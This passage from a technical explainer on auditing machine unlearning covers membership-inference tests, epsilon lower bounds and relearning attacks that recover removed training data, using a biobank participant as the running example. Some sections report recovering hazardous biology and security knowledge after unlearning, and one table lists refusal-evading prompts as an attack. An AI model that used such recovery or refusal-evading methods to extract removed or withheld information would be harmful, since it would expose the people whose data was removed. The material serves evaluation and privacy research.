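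To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the auditor should flag scores above 2.16, which catches only 37% of the models that did train on her scan. If the auditor starts out 50% sure that the model trained on it, a flag should raise that to 97%, while the absence of a flag should lower it only to 39%. So even with an effect this large, the test is far better at showing that a record is still there than at showing that it is gone.

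### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests, adapted here to the biobank. One is always right about a known group of 500 participants and guesses at random for the other 499,500. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every participant. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely exposes 500 people, while the second is useless.

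They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. This measure shows whether a test is reliable for even a few people. The low false positive rate also protects honest providers from false accusations. Suppose a provider properly retrained its model without data from the roughly 2,000 people who have fully withdrawn from UK Biobank, and an auditor then tested for each of them. A false positive rate of 10% would produce about 200 false accusations, compared with about two at 0.1%.

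The choice of measure makes a big difference to how LiRA compares with the simple loss test:

| Training data | Average accuracy, loss test | Average accuracy, LiRA | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, loss test | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 59.4% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 78.0% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
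| Wikipedia text | 50.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA's average accuracy is only about four percentage points higher than the loss test's, but it confidently identifies one member in twelve, while the loss test confidently identifies practically none. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the state of the art when the auditor can train enough shadow models.

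### Testing a model after unlearning

The original LiRA attack compares shadow models that trained on a record with shadow models that did not. An unlearned model fits neither group, because the provider changed the model after it trained on the record. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) adapts the attack into a test called U-LiRA. The first group of shadow models now trains on the record and then unlearns it by the provider's own method, while the second group is retrained without it. U-LiRA therefore tests for the difference that unlearning is supposed to eliminate.

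Most earlier papers on unlearning used population-wide attacks, which apply one rule to every record and need less computation. Hayes and colleagues tested whether these attacks had made unlearning look more effective than it was. They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's training photographs and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per network, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method. Each forget set contained 200 photographs from one category. Half of the models served as shadow models and half as targets.

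Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the best of the population-wide attacks were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning by the two strongest methods, the population-wide attack fell below 55%, which a researcher could easily have taken for near-complete forgetting. U-LiRA's margin over random guessing was two to three times as large. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs less compute may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though it understates how much each one leaves behind.

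The averages also hid differences between individual photographs. Every method made some of the removed photographs easier to identify than before, as well as some that nobody had asked to remove. With one method, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, membership became easier to infer for nearly 70% of the retained photographs. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes the model overfit to the retain set. A biobank that honours one withdrawal this way could slightly reduce the privacy of many participants who stayed.

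A participant's test result could also depend on the random order of the training data. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models that had trained on one photograph and then unlearned it, and the models differed only in that order. U-LiRA was usually confident and right, but it classified the photograph as a non-member in ten of them. An auditor who sees only one model cannot tell whether data order affected the result.

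Later work has mostly supported the main finding. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) uses a likelihood-ratio test that needs less computation and reports that most approximate methods fail to protect removed and retained records adequately. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) also criticizes the per-record audits because auditors have not properly chosen which records to test. An audit of typical records could miss a strong trace left by a rare one.

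*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes whether an outsider could learn that a removed record once existed from whether the record still influences the model. A single attack score tends to merge these two questions, and the distinction matters most when a method forgets too much.

### Forgetting too much

Raising the loss on the participant's record makes the model look less like one that trained on it, but only up to a point. In the stroke example, retrained models score about 1 on her scan. If the provider pushes the unlearned model's score down to −2, the model will pass a simple loss test because its loss is now very high, but U-LiRA will flag it because retrained models almost never score that low.

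Hayes and colleagues observed this in a language model, PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 of their own, which were random strings, invented private facts such as a person's salary, and false answers to simple questions. They then tried to make the model forget one of the three groups. After two passes of unlearning, U-LiRA identified the random strings poorly. By the tenth, it identified them as well as it had before unlearning, because the losses had overshot. For the private facts and false answers, its accuracy never fell below about 80%.

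One remedy is to stop unlearning each record at the right moment. Hayes and colleagues tried this with the random strings, leaving each one out of further unlearning once its loss passed the average for models that had never seen it. The losses of many omitted strings kept rising anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

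### A game in which retraining scores zero

An auditor who reports that a membership test was right 53% of the time needs to know how often it would have been right on a model retrained without the data. That baseline may not be 50%, because membership tests have biases. In one set of experiments in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024), several approximate methods did slightly better than retraining on a common membership score, even though retraining removes the data perfectly.

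One proposed measure of unlearning quality borrows the idea of a game from cryptography. The game starts by randomly splitting a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set the same size as the forget set. The provider trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. An adversary receives the unlearned model and records from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which set they came from. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "forget set" for records from the forget set and how often it does so for records from the test set, averaged over every possible split. Unlearning quality is 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve.

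A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the test set. Across all possible splits, every record appears equally often in each set, so any bias cancels out and the advantage is exactly zero. Averaging over every split would take far too long, but Tu and colleagues prove that two splits are enough to keep the advantage at zero, as long as the second swaps the forget and test sets.

Suppose a badly designed test labels every patient over 70 as part of the forget set. If 60 of the 100 people in the forget set and 40 of the 100 in the test set are over 70, the test seems to have an advantage of 60% − 40% = 0.2 against a retrained model. When the two sets swap roles, it scores 40% − 60% = −0.2, so the average is zero. Two unrelated random splits can't replace the swap, because if they overlap, an adversary can exploit the overlap to achieve an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

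Tu and colleagues also prove that (ε, δ)-unlearning limits the advantage:

advantage ≤ 2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1))

With δ = 0, the limit on the advantage is 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.92 at ε = 1. Beyond about ε = 1.1 it exceeds 1, the largest advantage possible, so it rules nothing out. The theory was checked on networks trained with differential privacy at ε values of 50 and above. Quality fell as ε rose, as expected, but the theorem guarantees nothing at those values, so the experiment hardly tested the limit itself.

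On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, retraining scored 0.993 for quality, and the best approximate method, selective synaptic dampening, scored 0.888. An unchanged model still scored 0.587, which Tu and colleagues attribute to weak attacks. They left out attacks tailored to each record, the kind Hayes and colleagues found most revealing, because these take so long to run. The swap gives the scale a sound zero point, but a weak attack can still make a bad method look fairly good.

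### From a test to a bound on ε

An auditor can turn a successful test into a statement about the provider's guarantee. (ε, δ)-unlearning limits the true positive rate at any given false positive rate, and rearranging that limit gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If a test flags 20% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones, and δ is negligible, then ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. This would violate a provider's guarantee of ε = 1.

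But the auditor can only estimate these rates and has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the test flagged 200 of 1,000 unlearned models and 10 of 1,000 retrained ones. Standard 95% confidence intervals put the true positive rate at 17.6% or more and the false positive rate at 1.8% or less, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least about 2.3. If the test instead flagged 20 of 100 unlearned models and 1 of 100 retrained ones, the estimated rates would be the same, but the lower bound on ε would fall to about 0.8, which would no longer contradict a promise of ε = 1.

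This calculation gives only a lower bound. It can disprove a provider's claim, but a result near zero doesn't confirm it, since a better test might have produced a higher number.

### How an audit can reach 142

Testing one record at a time can't produce large lower bounds on ε. To show that ε is at least 50, an auditor would need a false positive rate below e^(−50), and nobody can run enough models to measure that. Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid this problem by making thousands of guesses about a single model.

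The main experiment on CIFAR-100 set aside 4,500 photographs. In each run, a random half went into the training data and the provider's method then removed them, while the other half stayed out. The auditor used the unlearned model's outputs to pick the 3,000 photographs it was surest about and guess which half each belonged to. Random guessing would get about 1,500 right.

A small edge on each photograph adds up to a result that is wildly improbable by luck. Someone who correctly calls 100 coin flips, and can do it again and again, must have information that changes the odds by a factor of about 2^100, which is e^69. In the same way, many correct guesses prove that ε is large. (The theorem halves the figure, because it compares two unlearned models and each may differ from the retrained one by ε.)

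For methods without a valid proof, the lower bounds on ε were:

| Method | CIFAR-100, photographs removed at random | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step using the Hessian, plus noise | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.17 |

The Shakespeare experiments used a small network that predicts the next character in the plays, and removed every line belonging to particular roles. Gradient ascent left almost nothing that the audit could detect, so heuristic methods do not always produce large bounds. The Newton result is the most damaging because the version tested comes with a certificate. The certificate's proof assumes a convex loss, which the network does not have. The audit shows that a provider who relied on the certificate would have been badly wrong.

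The audit's lower bounds on ε were very small for model clipping and rewind-to-delete, the two certified methods whose proofs do cover neural networks. With model clipping, the bound stayed near zero even when the guaranteed ε was 100,000, which is too large to give any meaningful guarantee. Either the method forgets far better than its proof can show, or the audit failed to detect some of what the model retained.

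The contrast between the two groups is also less clear than it looks. Photographs removed by certified methods left such weak traces that Sarmasarkar and colleagues grouped them into six batches of 750 and guessed about whole batches. Because there are only 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, 100 runs of perfect guesses would prove an ε of only about 3.2 by their formula. The audit of model clipping could therefore never have returned a number like 142.5.

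The large bounds depend on an auditor who knows the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data, and who can run the provider's training and unlearning repeatedly on chosen data, with 50 practice runs before the real ones. This is fair to the certified methods because their guarantees hold even against such an auditor. An ordinary outsider would know much less and usually do worse. The calculation also sets δ to zero, so strictly it does not refute a certificate that allows a small δ.

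Most importantly for one participant, ε here covers the whole forget set. Each run removed about 2,250 photographs together, and an ε of 142.5 spread evenly over them is about 0.06 per photograph. The audit shows that the method left plenty of information about the group, but not that anyone could pick out a single member.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also checked how much their audit misses by running it on simple convex problems, where the effect of unlearning is easier to calculate. For a one-parameter model unlearned with a certified Newton step, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of 0.39 when the promised value was 1, and 2.5 when it was 10. Even with 200,000 test points and an easy case, an audit's lower bound can fall well short of the promised value.

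### When the test finds nothing

When a model passes a membership test, the test has failed to detect the record, which could mean that the record's influence is gone or that the test was poor. Some unlearning methods looked nearly perfect until Hayes and colleagues used U-LiRA, so a pass is not enough to assume that the influence is gone. U-LiRA can also miss remaining influence, because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. In an artificial example where the unlearned models' scores formed two separate humps, it was right about 58% of the time. Replacing the bell curve with a more flexible estimate raised that to nearly 80%.

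Auditors are usually advised to use the strongest attack available and repeat the audit when a better one appears. This is sensible, and it is how people test most security systems, but only a proof can limit attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a proof can only show that the provider ran a particular procedure, because different datasets can produce the same model.

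Large language models are especially hard to test. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that attacks that don't adjust for each record mostly identify non-members, as the loss test did on photographs, and that the standard procedure would require training too many models. An auditor who finds nothing in a large pretrained model therefore learns little. A model fine-tuned on a small private dataset is a much better candidate for testing. Hayes and colleagues' attack worked well with only 20 versions of PaLM 2 fine-tuned with their added examples and 20 without. A hospital that has fine-tuned a public model on its own patients' notes could run a similar test.

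Computing time can be a serious obstacle. An audit with 128 shadow models of each kind would need 256 training runs. At 14 hours each, as for MBZUAI's chest X-ray model, these would take about 150 days on the same equipment, not counting any unlearning. Retraining the model once without the participant's data would take far less time than testing whether an unlearning shortcut had worked for her.

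An audit is a better use of resources if it tests the unlearning method rather than one removal. The same shadow models can cover every record in the dataset, so a provider could run one large audit and rely on it for many withdrawals. Tu and colleagues found that methods kept the same ranking on smaller datasets, which suggests that a small trial could at least rule out poor methods. It would be riskier to assume that the size of the remaining trace carries over, particularly to a single record. Hayes and colleagues note that some unlearning methods work much worse on small forget sets, and one participant's records form a very small set.

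### Audits without shadow models

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that conventional membership tests learn to separate members from non-members, but then have to judge unlearned records, which resemble neither. Their method, statistical membership inference, measures how far the unlearned records have moved from the members towards the non-members. It is meant to avoid both the computation that conventional tests require and the assumption that a failed attack means a record has been forgotten.

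The auditor passes three sets of records through the unlearned model: retained records, records it never saw, and the forget set. For each set, the auditor collects the model's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes from each record. The method then looks for the mixture of the first two sets that best matches the third:

F_u ≈ (1 − ρ) · F_m + ρ · F_n

Here F_u, F_m and F_n are the distributions of features for unlearned records (the forget set), members and non-members. The share ρ runs from 0 (the unlearned records still look like members) to 1 (they look like records the model never saw). If a single feature averaged 10 for members, 4 for non-members and 5.5 for the forget set, matching the averages would give ρ = 0.75. The method itself matches the spread of many features at once, or uses a more stable variant based on kernels, a standard tool for comparing distributions.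 It also repeats the calculation on resampled forget sets to give a range for ρ.

Sun and colleagues report that their method beat all the membership attacks they compared it with, and it needs no extra training. But it assumes that unlearned records lie somewhere between members and non-members, and forgetting too much can break that assumption. If the feature averaged −2 for the forget set, the closest permitted match would be ρ = 1, and the auditor would report complete forgetting. The method also needs enough records to describe a distribution, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make the estimates unstable. A dozen scans from one participant is a very small sample.

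Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, object to testing whether unlearned and retrained models differ at all, because harmless details of the procedure can cause a difference. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, gives the example of two models trained from scratch on the same permitted data with different batch sizes. A sensitive test tells them apart and wrongly reports a failure to forget. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton instead test whether the unlearned model's outputs are closer to those of a retrained model or to those of the original.

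This relative test correctly passed the retrained models. The only approximate method that passed was training the model on random labels for the forget set. Fine-tuning, pruning and selective synaptic dampening failed, though Ribero cautions that the experiments used simplified versions of them. A model can pass and still keep much of what the participant asked the provider to remove. For example, a model that has moved 60% of the way from the original to the retrained model would pass because it is closer to the retrained one.

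In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also audit unlearning without a retrained model. Their method draws on "proof of ignorance", which means demonstrating that someone lacks a piece of knowledge. It doesn't need many shadow models or any change to the original training, so an auditor could apply it to an existing model. They tested it on ten unlearning methods and six datasets. Methods that deliberately worsen the model's performance on the forget set failed and damaged the model. Hessian-based methods also failed, even when they came with a formal certificate, which is consistent with Sarmasarkar and colleagues' findings.

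The two audits reach different conclusions about fine-tuning, however. Ye and colleagues conclude that methods based on it can make a model forget effectively, whereas Sarmasarkar and colleagues obtained a bound of 81.5 for further training on the retain set, and fine-tuning also failed Ribero's relative test. The versions and datasets differed, so each result may be right for the case it covers. But a provider that had fine-tuned its model after a withdrawal could truthfully say that the method had passed a published audit, so the participant would need to ask which audit it meant.

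## Can the removed information be brought back?

In a membership test, an auditor examines an unlearned model as the provider left it. The auditor can also run a relearning attack, which means training the model a little further to see whether the removed information returns. If brief training restores far more than the model could have learned from the new data, the information was still in the parameters.

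### How hidden information returns

Suppose a model stores the answer to a question about each of ten patients in a separate parameter. To answer, it multiplies the patient's parameter by a shared parameter b, which starts at 1. The provider unlearns all ten patients by setting b to 0. The model now outputs 0 for every patient, so it passes any test that checks only its answers.

An auditor who knows the right answers for two of the patients then trains the model on them. While b is 0, changing a patient's own parameter has no effect on the output, so the training starts by raising b. As b returns to 1, the other eight answers return too, although the auditor never supplied them.

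In a retrained model, those eight parameters would never have held the answers, so raising b would reveal nothing. The auditor should therefore give a retrained model the same extra training and compare the two:

hidden information = accuracy of the unlearned model after extra training − accuracy of the retrained model after the same extra training

The auditor tests both the unlearned model and the retrained model on records in the forget set that were left out of the extra training. Suppose the unlearned model's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. If the retrained model's accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, nearly all of this gain came from the extra training. If the retrained model's accuracy stays at 50%, the gain came from information that the provider had failed to remove.

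### Training on related text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can recover forgotten material by fine-tuning an unlearned language model on related text that does not contain the answers. The attacker has the unlearned model, but not the original model or the complete forget set. The attacker may not need a copy of the parameters, because some companies let customers fine-tune models through an online service.

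In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used ten authors from TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious writers. The original model correctly named "Le Petit Sultan" as one author's book. After unlearning by gradient ascent, it answered "Tensor Law". The researchers then trained the unlearned model on questions and answers about a different book by the same author, and it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. Since the author is invented, the model could have learned the title only from the forget set.

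In another experiment, researchers made a model forget text about the Harry Potter novels, then trained it on excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". The model could then name Hermione Granger again. This is weaker evidence because the model was a version of Llama 2, which had almost certainly encountered her name in its original training, so a model that had never been given the forget set would probably have known it too.

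Both attacks recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but worked less well after heavier unlearning. Longer relearning did not always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after more than 40 steps.

Further training on general information can be enough to bring back removed knowledge. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from a model. A second language model then rated the first model's answers to test questions at 1.27 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Hu and colleagues trained the first model further on paragraphs of general knowledge, based on public articles, that contained no direct answers to the test questions. The average rose to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning.

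Hu and colleagues think such attacks work because unlearning makes each word of a text less likely without breaking the associations between the words. They tested this by training a model on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared a chosen number of times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and measured how often it continued with "Mark":

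| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once in the original data | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The relearning text also mattered. In a similar test, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, compared with 20% of the time for a list of women's names and 9% for gibberish.

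### Testing facts the attacker did not supply

Related text may help a model guess an answer it no longer holds. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed their test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to rule this out. They collected facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and divided them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five groups, they trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Learning the years of some events should not help the model name the year of an unrelated one.

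Their definition of removal is strict. If the true answer had been different, the parameters after unlearning should not be predictably different. For the biobank participant, this would mean that nobody could work out from the parameters whether she had her stroke in 2011 or 2012. In the language of information theory, the condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained parameters, U is the unlearning procedure and Y is the answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. It can't be calculated directly for a large network, so Deeb and Roger use the accuracy after relearning as a rough guide. High accuracy means that information remains, while accuracy near chance suggests that little does.

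They tested three methods on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters: gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, RMU (which scrambles the model's internal activations), and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after relearning / accuracy of the original model after the same training

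For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the information was evidently still there. This rate slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple choice and a model can get about 25% right by guessing among four options. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 45.4 out of 55, or a recovery rate of 83%.

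The recovery rate uses the original model as its baseline, not a retrained one, because retraining a large language model without a few hundred widely known facts is impractical. Deeb and Roger therefore checked the design with random birth years for invented people. They took a model that had never learned these birth years and trained it on four of the five groups, and it got at most 31.2% of the fifth group right. The extra training had therefore taught it little or nothing about the people it was tested on.

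They also tested whether relearning could recover information they knew was present. They first taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of those years by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the information. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birth years and was 82% on those the model was meant to keep. After relearning, accuracy on the unlearned years rose to 83%.

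The results were different when Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, that is barely better than the 31.2% scored by a model that never learned the birth years. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind.

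Researchers have concluded that tests on fine-tuned information can make unlearning look more reliable than it is. TOFU has this weakness because researchers have to fine-tune a model on information about invented authors before testing whether that information can be removed. The finding is mildly encouraging for a hospital that has fine-tuned a public model on its patients' notes, since it also added the information by fine-tuning. The biobank's position may be worse if the provider trained its model on participants' records from the start.

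Failing to recover a fact does not prove that the model has forgotten it. The ten patients' answers came back together because the provider had hidden them all behind one parameter. If it had hidden each answer behind its own parameter, training on two patients would have revealed nothing about the other eight. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss information hidden this way.

### Forgotten photographs

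A well-known fact appears in many documents, so it is hard to say which training records a provider would have to remove. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, instead removed particular photographs from image classifiers. The classifiers were small enough to retrain without those photographs, which gave the researchers the right model for comparison.

In the main experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs and then unlearned 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The retrained model recognised slightly under half of the 500. Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on these pictures to about the same level, which looked like nearly perfect forgetting.

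Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each model for ten more passes through the retain set. This training included none of the 500 photographs, yet accuracy on them rose to nearly 100% for several of the unlearning methods. The retrained model's accuracy hardly changed, so the recovered information must have come from the unlearned models' parameters.

Training on random labels was one of the methods that failed badly, but it was the only approximate method to pass Ribero, Schrab and Gretton's relative test, which compares models' outputs. A model's outputs can evidently move most of the way to the retrained model's while its parameters still hold the information the provider meant to remove.

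The effect depended on the photographs being unusual. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed typical aeroplanes, the retrained model still recognised nearly all of them, so there was no lost accuracy to recover. Randomly chosen aeroplanes gave much the same result, since most of them are typical. But when the team removed unusual photographs from all ten categories, the retrained model's accuracy on them stayed very low, while many unlearned models again reached nearly 100%.

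An attacker may not need the original training data. Recovery was only somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with similar photographs that the model had never seen.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because they barely change the model's parameters. The models that recovered most easily were generally the ones closest to the original. The researchers also averaged the parameters of pairs of models in different proportions. Blends of the original and an easily reversed model stayed accurate at every proportion, but blends of the original and the retrained model became much less accurate in between. An easily reversed model is in effect still in the same low-loss region as the original, so a little ordinary training can return it to where it started.

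They therefore designed methods that push the parameters further from their original values. One adds random noise to every parameter and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Another rewards distance from the original parameters. Both resisted relearning much better than the older methods, but the most resistant models were also the least accurate on new photographs. Koloskova and colleagues' model clipping is similar but comes with a proof.

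### Compression and reworded questions

Some recovery methods need no further training. One is quantization, which compresses the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Companies often quantize large models to run them on cheaper hardware.

Compressing a model to four bits per parameter leaves only 16 possible values for each one. If the parameters range from −1 to 1, those values are about 0.13 apart. Suppose unlearning moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.50. Both numbers round to 0.47, so compression undoes the change. If this happens to most of the parameters, the compressed model will behave much like a compressed copy of the original.

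Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that compressing a model can restore knowledge after several unlearning methods (cited in Singh, Müller and colleagues' *Unlearning That Lasts*, 2025). In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, however, compression restored nothing before the models broke down at around 8 bits, although further training restored almost everything. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that language models are more vulnerable to compression because they have so many parameters that unlearning changes each one very little.

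Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared several ways of recovering information from one language model. They had used gradient ascent to process 100 removal requests in a row, covering scientific abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on this material was as follows:

| Model or attack | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% |
| Unlearned model | 0% |
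| Compression to 4 bits | 0% |
| Five examples from the forget set included in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded inputs | 0.03% |
| Prompt designed to get around a model's refusals | 0.03% |
| Relearning | 78.2% |

An auditor who tried only compression and clever prompts would have concluded that the information was gone. But unlearning had damaged the whole model. Even in a slightly gentler run, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Rewording a question will not help much if the model can hardly process any text, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well questioning works on a model that still functions.

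It also leaves open how much of the 78.2% was information about the forget set. Xu and colleagues tried three kinds of relearning text, in amounts up to the size of the forget set:

| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | Trained on the forget set | Trained on the retain set | Trained on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
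| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The first column is the least informative, because training on the forget set teaches the model the text it is then tested on. In the last column, training on unrelated text restored most of the accuracy. This may be partly because the model regained its general ability to predict text and code, which a model retrained without the forget set would also have. The comparison includes no such retrained model, so it cannot show how much of the recovery came from forget-set information that remained in the model.

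Questioning can be more effective when a model still works. Unlearning often trains a model not to answer particular wordings of a question, but other wordings still get the answer. Singh and colleagues tested this with 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They asked each question in 15 ways, both on its own and after three answered questions from the retain set. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model never gave it.

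By this standard, unlearned models scored up to 43 percentage points higher than when they were asked each question once. The original model's score also rose, by 31 points, so part of the increase comes from giving any model more chances to answer, not from a failure of unlearning.

Asking a question repeatedly can lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model has kept the data if the answer is easy to guess. Singh and colleagues avoided this by asking for specific names, dates and places. But many medical questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a participant has diabetes. A model guessing at random has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of answering such a question correctly at least once in ten attempts. An auditor would have to ask a retrained model the same questions to find out whether the unlearned model was doing better than guessing.

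Gupta and colleagues, who compared six methods on TOFU, also tried adversarial questions, meant to draw out answers that a model would normally withhold. With these questions, they recovered information in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts after unlearning, compared with 87.5% without it. Unlearning therefore gave little protection against this kind of questioning, even though several of the methods had scored above 0.91 for forget quality on plain questions. The figures do not show how often the same questions would have succeeded with a retrained model, which would also guess some answers correctly.

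### Models that seem to resist

Relearning may fail because the provider removed the information or because the provider ruined the model. Xu and colleagues ruined a model by processing 100 requests with larger changes to the parameters. Accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set fell to zero, and after relearning it recovered to only 2.1% and 1.8%, respectively. A provider who reports that relearning failed should therefore also report how well the model does everything else.

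An unlearned model can also resist relearning more than a retrained model would. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that have unlearned a category with generators retrained without it, after giving both 50 steps of training on 20 examples. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced the forgotten category less often than the retrained model did. With photographs of faces, all the unlearned models produced it more often. The digit models had evidently become worse at learning the category than a retrained model, so they also differed from what retraining would produce. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

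*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) provides better evidence that some methods resist relearning without ruining the model. It covers models that process both images and text. Relearning with 20% of the forgotten images raised accuracy on questions about them only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

Singh and colleagues did the most demanding of these tests. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its original answers to other questions. Its loss has an upper limit, so long training does not cause the runaway damage of gradient ascent. They unlearned their 100 historical questions with several methods, using 400 training steps for each, and then trained the models further on either unrelated facts or the retain set. The table shows how many of the forgotten questions each model could answer under their strict standard,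 which allows many wordings:

| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Training towards a refusal with a standard loss | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

JensUn also left the model's general answers about as good as before. But the length of the unlearning made a big difference. After 200 steps of unlearning, the JensUn model could answer none of the forgotten questions, but after training on the retain set, it could answer 23% of them. A provider who had stopped there and tested only the model's answers would not have known that some of the information could be recovered.

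In a harder test, Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned model on the forgotten questions about two of the five subjects and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 remaining questions after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. The original model could answer 76% of all the questions, which would be about 46 of these 60, so the attack recovered roughly a fifth of what it had known. Compressing the unlearned model to 8 or 4 bits recovered nothing.

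This result is much better than what Deeb and Roger found for the older methods, and it also concerns facts that a model learned in its original training. But it does not prove that the facts were removed. JensUn explicitly trains the model to refuse, whereas a retrained model would normally guess, and Deeb and Roger's test could miss facts that a model had learned to suppress one by one. The result also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Deeb and Roger defeated another method, designed to make fine-tuning harder, by trying many learning rates and training lengths. Singh and colleagues varied the number of steps in their main relearning tests but used only one learning rate.

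### What relearning can show about one participant

None of these experiments removed one person's records from a model trained on hundreds of thousands of people, but the name-pair experiment gives some idea of what might happen. A diagnosis that appears once in the participant's history is more like the pair that appeared once and never returned, while a chronic illness recorded at forty appointments is more like the pair that appeared seven times. The exact counts would not apply to a medical model, which may also be trained on the same records many times.

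The photograph experiments suggest that relearning matters most for unusual patients. If the participant has a common disease with typical scans, a retrained model will probably diagnose her correctly, and an auditor will see no difference between it and the unlearned model after further training, even though some influence of her data could remain. If her disease is rare, the retrained model may get it wrong, and a correct diagnosis from the unlearned model after further training would be a warning sign. Knolle and colleagues found that unusual patients were also the most exposed to membership tests.

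Deeb and Roger's test would be difficult to apply to her alone. Suppose she has twelve brain scans, and the auditor trains the unlearned model on six and tests it on the other six. All twelve show the same brain, so the first six could teach the model much of what it needs to recognise the rest. The auditor would have to train a model that had been retrained without her scans on the same six and see whether it improved as much.

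Training only on the retain set avoids this problem, but a single right or wrong diagnosis is still very little evidence. An auditor could get more evidence by combining the relearning test with a membership test, which uses the model's confidence as well as its answer. In the earlier stroke example, retrained models scored about 1 on the participant's scan, and the auditor flagged any score above 2.16. An unlearned model that scores 1.1 would pass. If further training on the retain set raised its score to 2.3, while retrained models given the same training still scored about 1, the auditor would have good evidence that some of her information had remained.

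Checking each removal by relearning would take many retrained models, and a provider that had even one could use it in place of the unlearned model. Relearning, like membership tests, is therefore better suited to judging an unlearning method in a small trial.

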